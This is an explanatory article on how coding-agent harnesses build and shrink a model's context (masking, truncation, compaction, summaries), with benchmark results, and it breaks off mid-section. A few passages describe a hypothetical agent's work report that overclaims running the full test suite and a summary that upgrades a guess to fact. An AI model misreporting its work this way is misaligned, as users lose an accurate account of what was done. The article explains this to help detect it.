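# How coding agents give a language model access to its context and session history

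## What does the model in a coding agent see, and what stays outside its view?

A coding agent is a program that does software work on request. It reads a project's files, runs commands, changes code and reports what it did to the user. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known products, and OpenCode is a popular open-source one. Each combines a large language model, which produces text, with a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), an ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs the commands the model generates and returns their output to the model.

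*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes the models as stateless, meaning they retain no information from earlier exchanges, so the harness has to rebuild and resend any information the model needs about the work so far. The model keeps what it learned in training, but that does not include the user's project or the command it requested a minute ago. If a user asks at the fiftieth step why a certain line changed, the model can answer only from text about the change that the harness has included in its input. If that text is missing, the model has to look up the change or guess.

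Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in per call.

### The agent loop

Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI all run the same basic loop, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, set out as an algorithm. In plain words it goes like this:

1. The harness starts from a system prompt (standing instructions about the model's role and the rules of the work) and a set of tool definitions, which describe each operation the model may request and the arguments it takes.
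2. The user sends a message, and the harness adds it.
3. The harness checks that everything fits into the context window, shortens it if necessary, and sends it to the model.
4. The model returns text and, if it wants something done, one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, for example to print a file or run a command.
5. The harness runs the calls and adds the tool results to the record: file contents, command output, error messages.
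6. The harness repeats steps 3 to 5 until the model returns a response without a tool call. That response goes to the user as the final report, and the harness waits for the next message.

Tirmazi and colleagues follow a short Codex session in which the user asks for a fix to a type error in main.py. On the first call, the model receives the system prompt, the tool definitions and the request, and it answers with a tool call that prints the file. On the second call, it receives all of that again plus the file's contents, and it requests a patch. On the third call, it also receives confirmation that the patch was applied, and it requests a test run. The test output is so long that the harness must shorten the record before making a fourth call. Depending on what the harness keeps, the model may lose the user's goal, its own diagnosis or the details of the test failure.

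The model writes requests and receives whatever text the harness returns. It never opens a file or runs a test itself. Its final report is also generated text, and nothing in the basic loop checks the report against what the commands did.

### An example session: repairing a payment test

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing payment test. The agent runs 60 commands to print files, search the code, make edits and rerun the test. Each command returns 2,500 tokens, so the results total 150,000 tokens. The model's context window is 200,000 tokens, which leaves 50,000 for the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's request and everything the model writes, including its final report.

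The figures are invented, but real sessions get longer than this. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of software repair tasks. The token total presumably counts text again each time the model reads it.

### Machine state, session log and visible context

"The session" can mean three different things, which may not match one another.

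| | What it is | In the payment session, after command 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine state | The files, databases and running programs as they are now | The edited payment code, plus whatever the test runs left behind |
| Session log | The stored record of messages, tool calls and tool results | 60 commands and 150,000 tokens of results |
| Visible context | The text the harness sends for one particular call | All of those results or only some, depending on the harness |

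The file contents in the model's context can be out of date. Suppose command 5 prints the payment module and command 20 edits it. The module's old text is still in the model's input, above the record of the edit, and the model has to work out which lines are still current. If a colleague or an automatic formatter changes the file in the meantime, the input doesn't show the change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that checks for such stale reads. When an edit no longer matches the file, OpenDev's harness adds a message telling the model that the file has changed and that it should read it again.

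There may even be two versions of the project on the same machine. Ark, a small agent that Valente built for teaching and research, works on a temporary copy and leaves the user's original directory alone. Its model ends by proposing a patch, which the harness applies to the copy only after the user approves it. Ark's system prompt forbids the model to say that the patch has been applied, because that hasn't happened yet when the model writes its response.

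The gap between the session log and the visible context is usually wider. Ark keeps every tool result in memory for the length of a run and writes its exchanges with the model to a trace file. It sends the model only the last four steps in full and a short list of the files read, the searches made and whether the tests have run. Under that rule, the model in the payment session would see only 10,000 of the 150,000 tokens of results when writing its final report. Larger agents omit less, but they also keep more than they send. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* separates the full transcript, which the harness stores on disk so that a user can resume the session, from the compact version it uses to build the next prompt. Harnesses produce the compact version by truncation (cutting a long result before the model receives it), masking (replacing an old result with a placeholder) and compaction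 (replacing a long stretch of the record with a shorter version, usually a summary).

Most harnesses carry a shortened version of the session history forward and leave the full log in storage, because summarizing the log again for every query would make the agent unusable. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to condense 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 each time, at the prices they cite, and takes about 26 minutes.

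The log, in turn, is an incomplete record of what happened on the machine. It holds what a command printed, which may leave out much of what the command did. A test run that prints "1 passed" may also have left rows in a database. If the user undoes an edit, the file returns to its earlier state, but the log can still show the edit. Some work never reaches the log. OpenDev can hand part of a task to a subagent, a second model instance with its own visible context, but it does not store the subagent's messages. The main agent receives only a summary.

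The model's context can also hold text that neither the user nor the model wrote. OpenDev's harness inserts reminders in certain situations, such as when the model reports that the job is finished but its task list still has open items. These reminders take the form of user messages because Bui found that models followed those more often than extra system instructions. The conversation a user sees on screen may therefore differ from what the model received.

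### Why harnesses keep the visible context small

The simplest reason to keep material out of the model's view is that the provider rejects any request whose input exceeds the context window, as Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains for Pi, another coding agent. Bui writes that tool results frequently take up 70 to 80% of the token budget, though he gives no measurement to support that range. In the payment session, they took up 75%. A single result can also be very large. In early versions of OpenDev, one run of a long test suite could add 30,000 tokens, the same amount as twelve commands in the payment session.

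Cost and delay weigh on a session long before it reaches the limit. The harness resends the record at every step, so the model reads the first result 60 times, the second 59 times, and so on down to the last, which it reads once:

2,500 × (60 + 59 + … + 1) = 2,500 × 60 × 61 / 2 = 4,575,000 tokens.

That is about thirty times the 150,000 tokens that the commands returned, and it excludes the system prompt, the tool definitions and the model's own messages. At $10 per million input tokens, the price Tirmazi and colleagues quote for Claude Fable 5, reading the tool results alone would cost nearly $46.

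Prompt caching removes much of this expense. The provider stores its processing of the beginning of an input and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. In the payment session, each call extends the one before it. If the cache never misses, the provider processes each result once at the full rate, 150,000 tokens in all, and the other 4,425,000 come from the cache. This lowers the bill and reduces some of the waiting, but it does not change the price of the model's output or the size of the visible context. The last call still contains 150,000 tokens of results, which take up just as much of the window, and the model still has to find the relevant lines among them.

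Caching also complicates trimming earlier context. Earendil stresses that the match must be exact from the first token, so a change near the beginning prevents the provider from using the cache for anything after it. If the harness shortens the result of command 10 once all 60 commands have run, the provider has to reprocess the 50 results that follow, which total 125,000 tokens. The token counts in *You don't need long context* (2026) show this trade-off. When coding agents ran with smaller context windows, the number of newly processed tokens generally rose while the number of cached tokens fell.

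Agents may not need much of what they read. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) told models where in a project to make a change and varied only how the code appeared in their input. Compressed versions of the code worked as well as whole files and used 19,000 context tokens per resolved issue instead of 94,000. In normal use, however, an agent isn't told where to make the change, and much of its reading goes into finding out.

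### Context rot

The third reason to keep the visible context small is that models tend to do worse as their input grows, even well below the window's limit. This is called context rot, and the usual reference is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). It tested 18 models on simple tasks, holding the task constant and changing the length of the input. Chroma sells retrieval software and so has an interest in the finding, but the design was careful and the company released its code.

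In one of its experiments, models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations, once with a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Some of the loss came from refusals to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote that a history contained no dates for two events when it did. In another experiment, the models only had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times with a single different word inserted, and all of them became less reliable as the text got longer.

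A model working from a long history has to find the relevant passage and then use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to test the second step separately. They put all the necessary information at the start of the input and the question at the end, filled the space between with irrelevant text, and checked separately that the model could recite the information word for word. At 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Across five models and several tasks, the losses ranged from 13.9% to 85%. Results were more mixed when the filler was blank space. With 30,000 blank tokens between the information and the question, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics problems fell by 7.0 from 87.8, while a Gemini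 model's rose by 6.2.

These models are old now, but newer ones also do worse as inputs get longer, though for some the decline starts at greater lengths. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some dropped sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12.0 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and the open model GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points at 128,000 to 5.8 at 1 million. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, did well on several of its baseline tasks at about 128,000 tokens, but their scores dropped sharply when the tasks became harder. A model that can answer an easy question at a given length may therefore fail a harder one at the same length.

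*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that models do worse on long inputs because other content draws attention from the evidence they need, not because of length itself. In 126,473 trials, the share of the model's attention that the evidence received explained 35 to 58% of the variation in performance losses, while length explained 2 to 8%. With neutral filler, four of the five models kept at least 97% accuracy up to 4,000 tokens, and one of those four did so up to 32,000. All five models are small by current standards (at most 3 billion parameters), so the result may not carry over to the models in commercial agents. However, Chroma found a similar effect in much larger models, where one sentence that resembled the right answer but wasn't it lowered accuracy, and four such sentences lowered it further.

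If the problem is competition between similar passages, coding agents are vulnerable to it. The payment session could easily contain several versions of the same module and a dozen outputs of the same test. These would be nearly identical and mostly out of date, so the old copies would compete with the current ones.

There is less direct evidence on coding, and it is harder to interpret. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes measuring a model's effective context length, the largest input at which it still reaches a set level of reliability on a defined kind of work. It cites LONGCODEU, a 2025 benchmark of long-code understanding, in which the performance of nine models declined substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although their context windows ranged from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. The payment session passes 32,000 tokens at its thirteenth command. Bui describes a related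 problem from practice, in which a model told to run the tests after every edit did so for the first few turns but had quietly stopped after 20 tool calls, with the instruction still in its input.

Whole sessions make it difficult to separate the effect of context length from that of task difficulty, because long sessions are usually hard ones. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), agents made series of repairs that depended on one another. From the shallowest tasks to the deepest, the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Context rot alone doesn't explain the drop, because the deeper tasks still had much lower success rates among runs with prompts of similar length. *LOCA-bench* (2026) separates the two effects more cleanly by keeping the agent's task the same while enlarging the environment, which increases the amount the agent has to read.

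Experiments that shrink the context have had mixed results. *You don't need long context* tested smaller windows on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in several programming languages. The best of these windows raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.7 percentage points (about five tasks) and that of GPT 5.6 Sol by 0.7 (about two). Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found the opposite on synthetic exercises such as tracking account balances. The log-odds of success fell by 0.69 for each doubling of the number of steps with a shortened history, compared with 0.44 with the full history. Most of Mittal's models are small or old, but the direction of the effect is plausible, because a shortened history can lack something the next step needs. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) shows how easily harm from missing information can be mistaken for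 harm from length. An agent performed very badly when given a long description of a project, and a control run traced the failure to exact names that the long description had left out.

Removing stale and competing text should help the model, while removing text the task depends on should harm it. For current coding agents, the measured gain from a smaller context window by itself is a few points.

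### Accuracy and faithfulness

The model's final message is a work report, an account of what the agent did and found. The report is faithful if the session log supports its claims about the agent's actions and results. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, which is whether the answer or the code is right. Accuracy can be checked by testing the code or comparing the answer with the facts.

Suppose the agent in the payment session repairs the fault correctly, then reports, "I fixed the rounding error and ran the full test suite; everything passes." According to the log, it ran only the payment test. The report is unfaithful even though the fix is correct, because the agent claims work it did not do. Such a claim is called an overclaim, and it would still be one if the full suite turned out to pass.

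Suppose the repair fails and the agent reports, "The payment test still fails. I tried two changes, neither helped, and I reverted both." The log matches this report, so the user knows the state of the code even though it doesn't work.

Passing tests do not guarantee accuracy either. Valente gave Ark ten small maintenance tasks, with visible tests for the agent and hidden ones for the evaluation. In one task, Ark had to make a shop program reject invalid orders. Its patch passed every visible test, but the hidden tests showed that the program still raised the wrong kind of error when a customer record had no identifier. A report that the visible tests passed would have been faithful even though the repair was wrong.

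The two questions also draw on different records. Checking whether the model's report is faithful means comparing it with the session log, but the model writes the report from its visible context. In the payment session under Ark's rule, the model would have to account for 60 commands while seeing the results of only the last four.

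## How does the harness cut and summarise the visible context?

A harness can shrink the visible context in four ways. From mildest to most drastic, it can truncate one long result, mask old results, delete whole messages, or compact the history into a summary. Most harnesses combine several of them.

### From truncation to compaction

The harness truncates a long result before the model receives it. When a file is longer than 30,000 characters, Bui's OpenDev returns the first 10,000 and the last 10,000, with a marker in between to show that text is missing. This suits code, because the start of a source file usually has the imports and class declarations and the end often has recent additions. It suits test output less well, because the one failure that matters may be in the middle. The model can request the missing lines of a file, since OpenDev's read command accepts a starting line, but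 it may have to run a command again to see the missing output.

Masking replaces older tool results, which the model has already read, with placeholders. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) defines it with one number, M, the count of recent results to keep. At step t, the harness sends result i in full if i ≥ t − M. Otherwise it sends a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." The model's own messages and tool calls stay, so the model can see that it ran the tests at step 12 but not what they printed. It can recover the contents of an unedited file by reading the file again. Rerunning a test doesn't recover the old output, because the code has changed in the meantime and the test may now print something else. The old output remains only in the session log. Masking slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it, because messages, calls and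 placeholders still accumulate.

Deletion removes whole messages, including tool calls. The harness usually does this with a sliding window, keeping the system prompt, the task and the latest turns and dropping everything in between. Microsoft's *Agent Harness in Agent Framework* (2026) has sample code for a shopping assistant that shortens tool results once the conversation passes seven messages and applies a sliding window once it passes four turns. The sample conversation ends with a fifth question, "What was the first product I asked about?", and by then the window may have dropped the answer. Unless the harness leaves a note about the deletion, the model has no sign that anything is missing and so no reason to look for it.

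In compaction, the harness asks a model to summarize the history, then sends the summary in place of that history, usually followed by the latest messages unchanged. The summary briefly covers the goal, the progress and the plan. The working model can't tell from the summary alone which phrases match the log and which are the summarizing model's own.

The original messages can be recovered only if the harness stores them. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source agents. Codex, Gemini CLI and the research agent SWE-agent keep the raw history and build a filtered view of it for each call. OpenHands stores every event permanently and adds a marker where a summary stands in for older events. Aider overwrites its list of older messages with the summary. Even when the original messages survive, the model can use them only if the harness provides a way to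 search or open them.

### How current harnesses do it

Summarising is the most common method. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven harnesses, lists seven that compact when the context reaches a threshold. The harnesses below differ mainly in when they act and what they try before summarising. They also change quickly, so each rule holds only for the version or date given.

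| Harness | When it acts | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex v0.125.0 | At a token threshold set for each model, below the context window | Summarizes the whole history | Tirmazi and colleagues |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Summarizes within 13,000 tokens of the usable window | Tries cheaper steps first, such as shrinking large tool results | *Harness Engineering*; Tirmazi and colleagues |
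| OpenCode, 2026 | At a token threshold | Masks tool results older than the latest 40,000 tokens, then summarizes | Rombaut |
| Gemini CLI, 2026 | At a configurable percentage of the window | Writes a structured summary, then checks it | Tirmazi and colleagues; Rombaut |
| Cline, 2026 | When the model asks, or at a token threshold | Summarizes | Rombaut |
| Pi, August 2026 | Near the limit of the window, normally after a turn ends | Keeps the latest 20,000 tokens unchanged and summarizes the rest | Earendil |
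| OpenDev, 2026 | In stages, at 80, 85 and 90% of the window | Replaces older results with pointers, then deletes old results, then cuts further; summarizes last | Bui |

Codex can compact before a turn or in the middle of one. Before a turn, it clears the initial context (the standing material that opens a session) and supplies a fresh copy with the user's next message. If it reaches the limit while the model is working through tool calls, it inserts the initial context above the latest user message. According to Rombaut, the model learned in training to expect it there. After compacting, Codex warns the user that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to ...", as Tirmazi and colleagues report.

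Claude Code's scheme is harder to determine. Rombaut left Claude Code out because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without a public source repository. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, built their own version of the scheme for comparison. Their version first clears old tool results but keeps the tool calls and the five latest results. It asks a model for a structured summary only if clearing those results doesn't free enough room.

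OpenCode similarly keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of results and replaces older results with short markers. In the payment session, it would keep the last 16 results and replace the other 44, freeing nearly 110,000 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), which compares compaction methods inside OpenCode, reports that this pruning runs only if it would free at least 20,000 tokens. This minimum makes sense because each pruning breaks the prompt cache. If pruning isn't enough, a separate compaction agent writes the summary, and the user can choose a cheaper model for that agent.

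Of the 13 agents Rombaut studied, only Gemini CLI checked its own summaries. After each summary, the harness makes another model call, named a "Probe" in the code, to ask whether any critical information is missing. This adds one model call to each compaction and could catch a lost file name or error message. But the check also relies on a model's judgment, and Rombaut, who deliberately ran no benchmarks, doesn't report how often it finds a loss. The mechanism may have changed since then, because *Harness Engineering* describes a newer design, consolidated in versions 0.43 to 0.45, with separate modules for rolling summaries, truncation, masking and state snapshots.

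Cline gives the model a tool for requesting compaction. A token threshold can trigger compaction halfway through a repair, while a model can wait until the repair is finished. But a model can misjudge what it no longer needs. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 decided when to compact. Depending on the model, they later retrieved archived material after 3.5 to 18.6% of their compactions, and those figures are lower bounds.

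Some harnesses keep original text available after summarising the conversation. Mistral Vibe sends the user's earlier messages along with the summary, so the model still has the task in its original wording. OpenDev saves the full conversation to a file and includes the file's path in the summary, so the model can look there if it notices that something is missing.

### The payment session, masked and summarized

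Suppose the harness keeps the latest 6 of the payment session's 60 results and replaces the other 54 with pointers of 15 tokens each, about the length OpenDev uses:

6 × 2,500 + 54 × 15 = 15,810 tokens.

This removes almost 90% of the 150,000 tokens, but with prompt caching it saves much less than 90% of the cost. Suppose the harness masks older results before each call and keeps the latest 6. Without caching, the model would read about 885,000 tokens of results at full price over the session instead of 4,575,000. With caching, each newly masked result changes the input six results from the end, so the provider has to reprocess 15,000 tokens at full price on each call instead of 2,500. Cached tokens cost about a fifth to a sixth of the full price for the models that Nguyen and colleagues used. At a sixth, reading the results costs as much as 836,000 full-price tokens with masking and 887,500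 without it, a saving of only 6%. To address this, SWE-agent has a setting that masks results in batches, so that the start of the input stays the same over several calls.

A summary takes the session in a different direction. Under Pi's rule, the latest 20,000 tokens stay unchanged, which is the last 8 results if one ignores the model's own messages. A model then condenses commands 1 to 52. Pi's prompt asks for sections on the goal, the progress and the key decisions, so the result might look like this, with the reworded parts in italics:

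> Goal: Fix the failing test test_payment_total. *Do not change the refund code.*
>
> Progress: *The cause was the rounding in line 42 of payment.py.* *Replaced float rounding with Decimal.* *Tests pass.*
>
> Key decisions: *Use Decimal for all amounts.*

Suppose the session log shows that the user asked the agent to leave the refund code alone "for now". The summary has turned this temporary limit into a permanent one. Early in the log, the model wrote that line 42 was "probably" the cause, but the summary states this as fact. The line about Decimal describes the patch fairly but leaves out the exact code. It also leaves out the reason for choosing Decimal, which was that storing whole cents would break an existing report. "Tests pass" replaces the output of command 48, which was "1 passed" for a single test.

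The last change matters most for the work report. If the model tells the user, based on the summary, that the tests pass, the user may reasonably assume that the full suite passes. The report would then be unfaithful even though the model repeated the summary accurately.

Masking would have kept the user's "for now" and the model's "probably", because it doesn't change messages. It would have removed "1 passed" but kept the tool call, from which the model could see that only one test was run.

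### Masking compared with summaries

Summaries require an extra model call and introduce new wording. In 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether they lead to better code. They ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects, and compared three rules: sending the full history, masking all but the latest 10 results, and summarizing 21 turns at a time while leaving the latest 10 unchanged. They used five model configurations from the Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 families, all much less capable than today's models.

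Both methods cut the cost roughly in half in four of the five configurations. With the strongest model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 53.4% of the tasks with the full history, 54.8% with masking and 53.8% with summaries. These differences are within the margins of error, which are more than 4 points each way. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, where success fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries. Both drops were statistically significant.

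Runs were often longer with summaries than with masking. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, for example, averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the model to stop. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and with the small Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead.

Masking had to be retuned for a different harness. When the researchers moved it from SWE-agent to OpenHands and still kept only the latest 10 results, performance dropped sharply, and it recovered only when they kept 58. They attribute this to OpenHands leaving failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, which SWE-agent removes, so the latest 10 results in OpenHands may contain little useful material.

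They also tried masking first and summarizing only after 43 turns, with the summarizing model reading the original results rather than the placeholders. On 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone. With poorly chosen settings, the combination was less cost-efficient because the two methods disrupted the cache differently. Claude Code and OpenCode now follow roughly the same order. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still describes masking as competitive with summarizing, and says summarizing is the default in production harnesses.

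Such crude methods may work for coding partly because the project's files preserve much of the work. A model whose context no longer includes an edit can open the file and see it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) offers some support. It compacted the context 25, 50 and 75% of the way through tasks and measured how well agents did afterwards, averaging over twelve models that performed the compaction. With later compaction, the score rose from 64.0% to 72.7% to 86.1% on coding tasks, but fell from 52.9% to 42.6% to 34.6% on search tasks. Late in a coding task, most of the result is already on disk, whereas the findings of a search may exist only in the context. Coding scores probably also rose partly because agents had less left to do after later compaction.

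Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, tested replacing old copies of web pages in a browser agent's history with short descriptions of what had changed from one step to the next. They ran 82 web tasks three times each with the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT. Input fell from 23,900 to 6,300 tokens per step, and the success rate rose by 1.1 percentage points, or about three of the 246 runs. This gain is too small to count as an improvement, but the result suggests that the old pages were of little use.

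This applies only partly to coding. A web page usually goes out of date as soon as the agent clicks something, so a record of changes is often all the agent needs. A source file that the agent read at step 5 may still be current at step 50, and the agent may need its exact text to make an edit. The nearest equivalent in coding is a file that the agent has edited several times, because the earlier copies are out of date. The descriptions in cotomi Act also came from fixed rules that compare two versions of a page, so they are less likely to contain invented details than a model's summary.

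### CliffCompaction

CliffCompaction, which Nguyen and colleagues published in September 2026, takes the opposite approach to a summary. It only truncates or drops text, and it never compacts the output of an earlier compaction. The harness lets the context grow untouched until it reaches a token limit, then applies these rules:

- Keep the system prompt and the user's first message in full.
- Keep the latest few turns unchanged.
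- Cut each of the model's older thoughts to 300 characters.
- Cut each older tool call to a short signature, usually the first 150 characters or the tool's name and main arguments.
- Keep an older tool result if it has at most 500 characters, and drop it otherwise.
- Drop everything that remains from the previous compaction.

Let C(t − 1) be what the last compaction left behind, and L(t) the material added since. The visible context is C(t − 1) followed by L(t). When it reaches the limit, the harness builds C(t) from L(t) alone and discards C(t − 1). The context therefore drops sharply at each compaction, to about the same size each time.

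If the harness compacted the payment session after commands 20, 40 and 60, the model would be left with excerpts only from commands 41 to 60. The second compaction would have removed the diagnosis from the start of the session, unless the model had restated it after the first compaction. Nguyen and colleagues rely on the model to restate such information. The model can see the previous excerpts as it works, so some of their content carries over into its later messages.

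The model can recover a dropped file by repeating the tool call, but this doesn't work for everything the harness drops, as the paper says it does. An old test run is gone once the code has changed, and a long command cut at 150 characters may no longer be complete. The paper also says that the user's instructions survive for two full stretches, but its published algorithm has no rule for keeping user messages other than the first and those in the latest turns. This makes no difference on benchmarks with a single opening request, but in a real session, a correction the user makes halfway through could disappear.

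The method was tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line. With the full context, the open model Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% of the tasks at $0.40 per task. The table gives its results with lower context limits, using either CliffCompaction or the benchmark harness's built-in summaries.

| Context limit | CliffCompaction | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 61.4%, $0.24 | 58.4%, $0.24 |
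| 16,000 tokens | 61.4%, $0.19 | 55.5%, $0.26 |
| 8,000 tokens | 50.0%, $0.25 | 43.0%, $0.60 |

The gain over the full context is about two tasks, which is within the variation between runs, while the advantage over summaries at 16,000 tokens is about five tasks, well outside that variation. These limits are very low compared with the windows of commercial agents, so the harness compacts far more often than it normally would. A test on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was closer to ordinary use, running GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code with a typical peak of 45,000 tokens for both methods. The model solved 76.7% of tasks with CliffCompaction and 71.0% with Claude Code's own compaction, compared with 73.0% at the default limit of 200,000 tokens.

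The cost fell because agents reread so much context. For another model, GLM 5.1, cached reads made up 78% of the bill without compaction. A limit of 16,000 tokens cut the cost of these reads from $0.43 to $0.09 per task, while the extra processing after each compaction added only $0.06. These estimates assume perfect caching, but Kimi's actual bills were mostly close to them.

KernelBench sessions are much longer. The agent writes GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and keeps trying to make them faster. Nguyen and colleagues used the benchmark's 50 hardest problems and measured the average speedup over standard PyTorch code, counting a problem without a correct kernel as 0.1×. Without compaction, Kimi K2.7 reached 1.30×. With CliffCompaction and a limit of 128,000 tokens, it reached 2.23× after 200 steps and 3.58× after 400.

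Much of that difference arises because compaction lets runs continue when the window would otherwise be full. Without it, 98% of the runs filled the model's window before step 200, half of them by about step 99. At equal cost, the gap was smaller but still large, at 2.02× with compaction and 1.30× without. The comparison with other ways of shortening the context is a better test of CliffCompaction itself. That comparison also used Kimi K2.7, with a limit of 16,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 400 steps on KernelBench.

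| Method | SWE-bench Verified, solved | KernelBench, speedup | KernelBench, cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 72.8% | 2.86× | $21.52 |
| Summaries | 70.3% | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Masking, then summaries | 71.0% | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3% | 3.58× | $8.32 |

On the short repair tasks, the 2025 result that summaries are no better than simpler methods still holds with newer models, and here summaries came last. On the long sessions, summaries beat both the sliding window and the version that masks first. They also cost much less, because the other two kept changing old text and losing the cache. The finding that simple masking is as good as a summary therefore seems to apply to short tasks. CliffCompaction's lead over summaries on KernelBench is only 0.11×, and the results have no error ranges, so the two may be equally good there.

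### Should a harness reword the history or only cut it?

Tirmazi and colleagues separate methods that select pieces of the existing history from methods that generate new text. Generated text can be much shorter. For example, a dozen nearly identical test outputs can become one sentence that none of them contains, "the test failed until the switch to Decimal". A summary can also connect a plan with the reasons for it when the two are 30 steps apart. Each new summary can include the previous one, so a decision from the first hour of a session can still be in view in the tenth, although CliffCompaction gives this up by design.

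The argument for keeping the original words is that errors don't build up. Excerpts leave things out, but they don't restate a guess as a fact. When a harness summarizes a summary, the model writing the new version can't see the evidence behind the old one. In the payment session, its input would include "Tests pass" but not the fact that there was only one test, and the next version might describe the payment code as finished and tested.

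How the model behaves afterwards may matter as much. Nguyen and colleagues found that Kimi K2.7, with the full context, reopened files it had already read 10.9 times per SWE-bench task. CliffCompaction added 5.0 of these rereads and summaries added 2.4. With summaries, the agent also opened slightly fewer new files. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model treats a plausible paraphrase as sufficient and is less likely to go back to the source, while an obvious gap prompts it to look. But the summaries may have contained what the model needed, in which case fewer rereads would be a benefit. The success rate was about one percentage point lower with summaries, which is weak evidence for the first explanation.

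Keeping text verbatim also has problems. Cutting a thought at 300 characters can remove a later sentence that qualifies it. A wrong guess preserved word for word is still wrong, and an exact copy of an old file can mislead the model more than an accurate note that the file has changed. CliffCompaction doesn't avoid rewording entirely either, because information from before the previous compaction survives only if the model paraphrased it.

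The experiments by Lindenbauer and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues measured whether the code worked, not whether the agents' final reports matched their logs, so the effect of rewording on faithfulness remains an inference from how the methods work. The differences in accuracy are small enough that a harness can choose a method by the kind of text. The user's instructions, the commands and short test results take up little room, and their exact wording matters, so there is a good case for copying them. The plan and the reasons behind it are better suited to a summary, which a model should preferably write from the stored log instead of from the previous summary.

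## What must a summary lose?

There are far fewer short texts than long ones, so when harnesses replace long histories with short summaries, some different histories must get the same summary. *KVMem* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that sees only the summary can't reliably answer a later question that depends on the difference between two such histories, because its input is the same in both cases. For example, the line "Tests pass" in the payment session's summary could stand for "1 passed" or "214 passed", and even a perfect model can't tell from that line which one the test command printed.

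Keeping the number would have solved that problem, but the summarizing model has to choose what to keep before the next question arrives. A longer summary lowers the risk but takes up more of the context window. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) treats this as a rate–distortion problem, which means balancing the size of a compressed record against the errors it causes. Tirmazi and colleagues work out how short a summary can be if a model has to answer a given kind of question from it.

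### The selection game and the generation game

They describe compaction as a game between the harness and an adversary, which stands for whatever the session will need later. The history is a collection of items, such as file names, error messages, decisions and instructions. The compacted version has a budget, which limits its size.

In the selection game, the harness keeps some of the items verbatim, and their total size must not exceed the budget. Then a question arrives, and the harness gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well the kept items answer it. Masking and the sliding window are selection methods.

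In the generation game, the harness may write any message that fits the budget. The message can merge items, reorder them or use words that appear nowhere in the history. After the question arrives, a model answers it from the message alone. The message can be a model's summary or a verbatim copy of some items. Because verbatim copies are allowed, the best generated message is at least as good as the best selection of the same size.

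In both games, the kinds of question are known in advance, but the specific question is not. Tirmazi and colleagues measure both the harness's average error over likely questions and its worst-case error over all of them. A summary that covers the latest steps well may have a low average error and still fail when the user asks about something from the first hour.

### A summary is a one-way message

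Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how much two parties must tell each other to solve a problem together. By convention, Alice holds some data, and Bob holds a question or data of his own. In the one-way version, Alice sends Bob a single message, and he has to answer without asking her anything. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), define the one-way complexity of a problem as the shortest message length that is enough for every input.

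If Alice and Bob each hold a string of 0s and 1s and want to know whether the total number of 1s is odd or even, Alice only has to send Bob one bit, indicating whether her own count is odd or even. For other problems, she has to send nearly her whole string.

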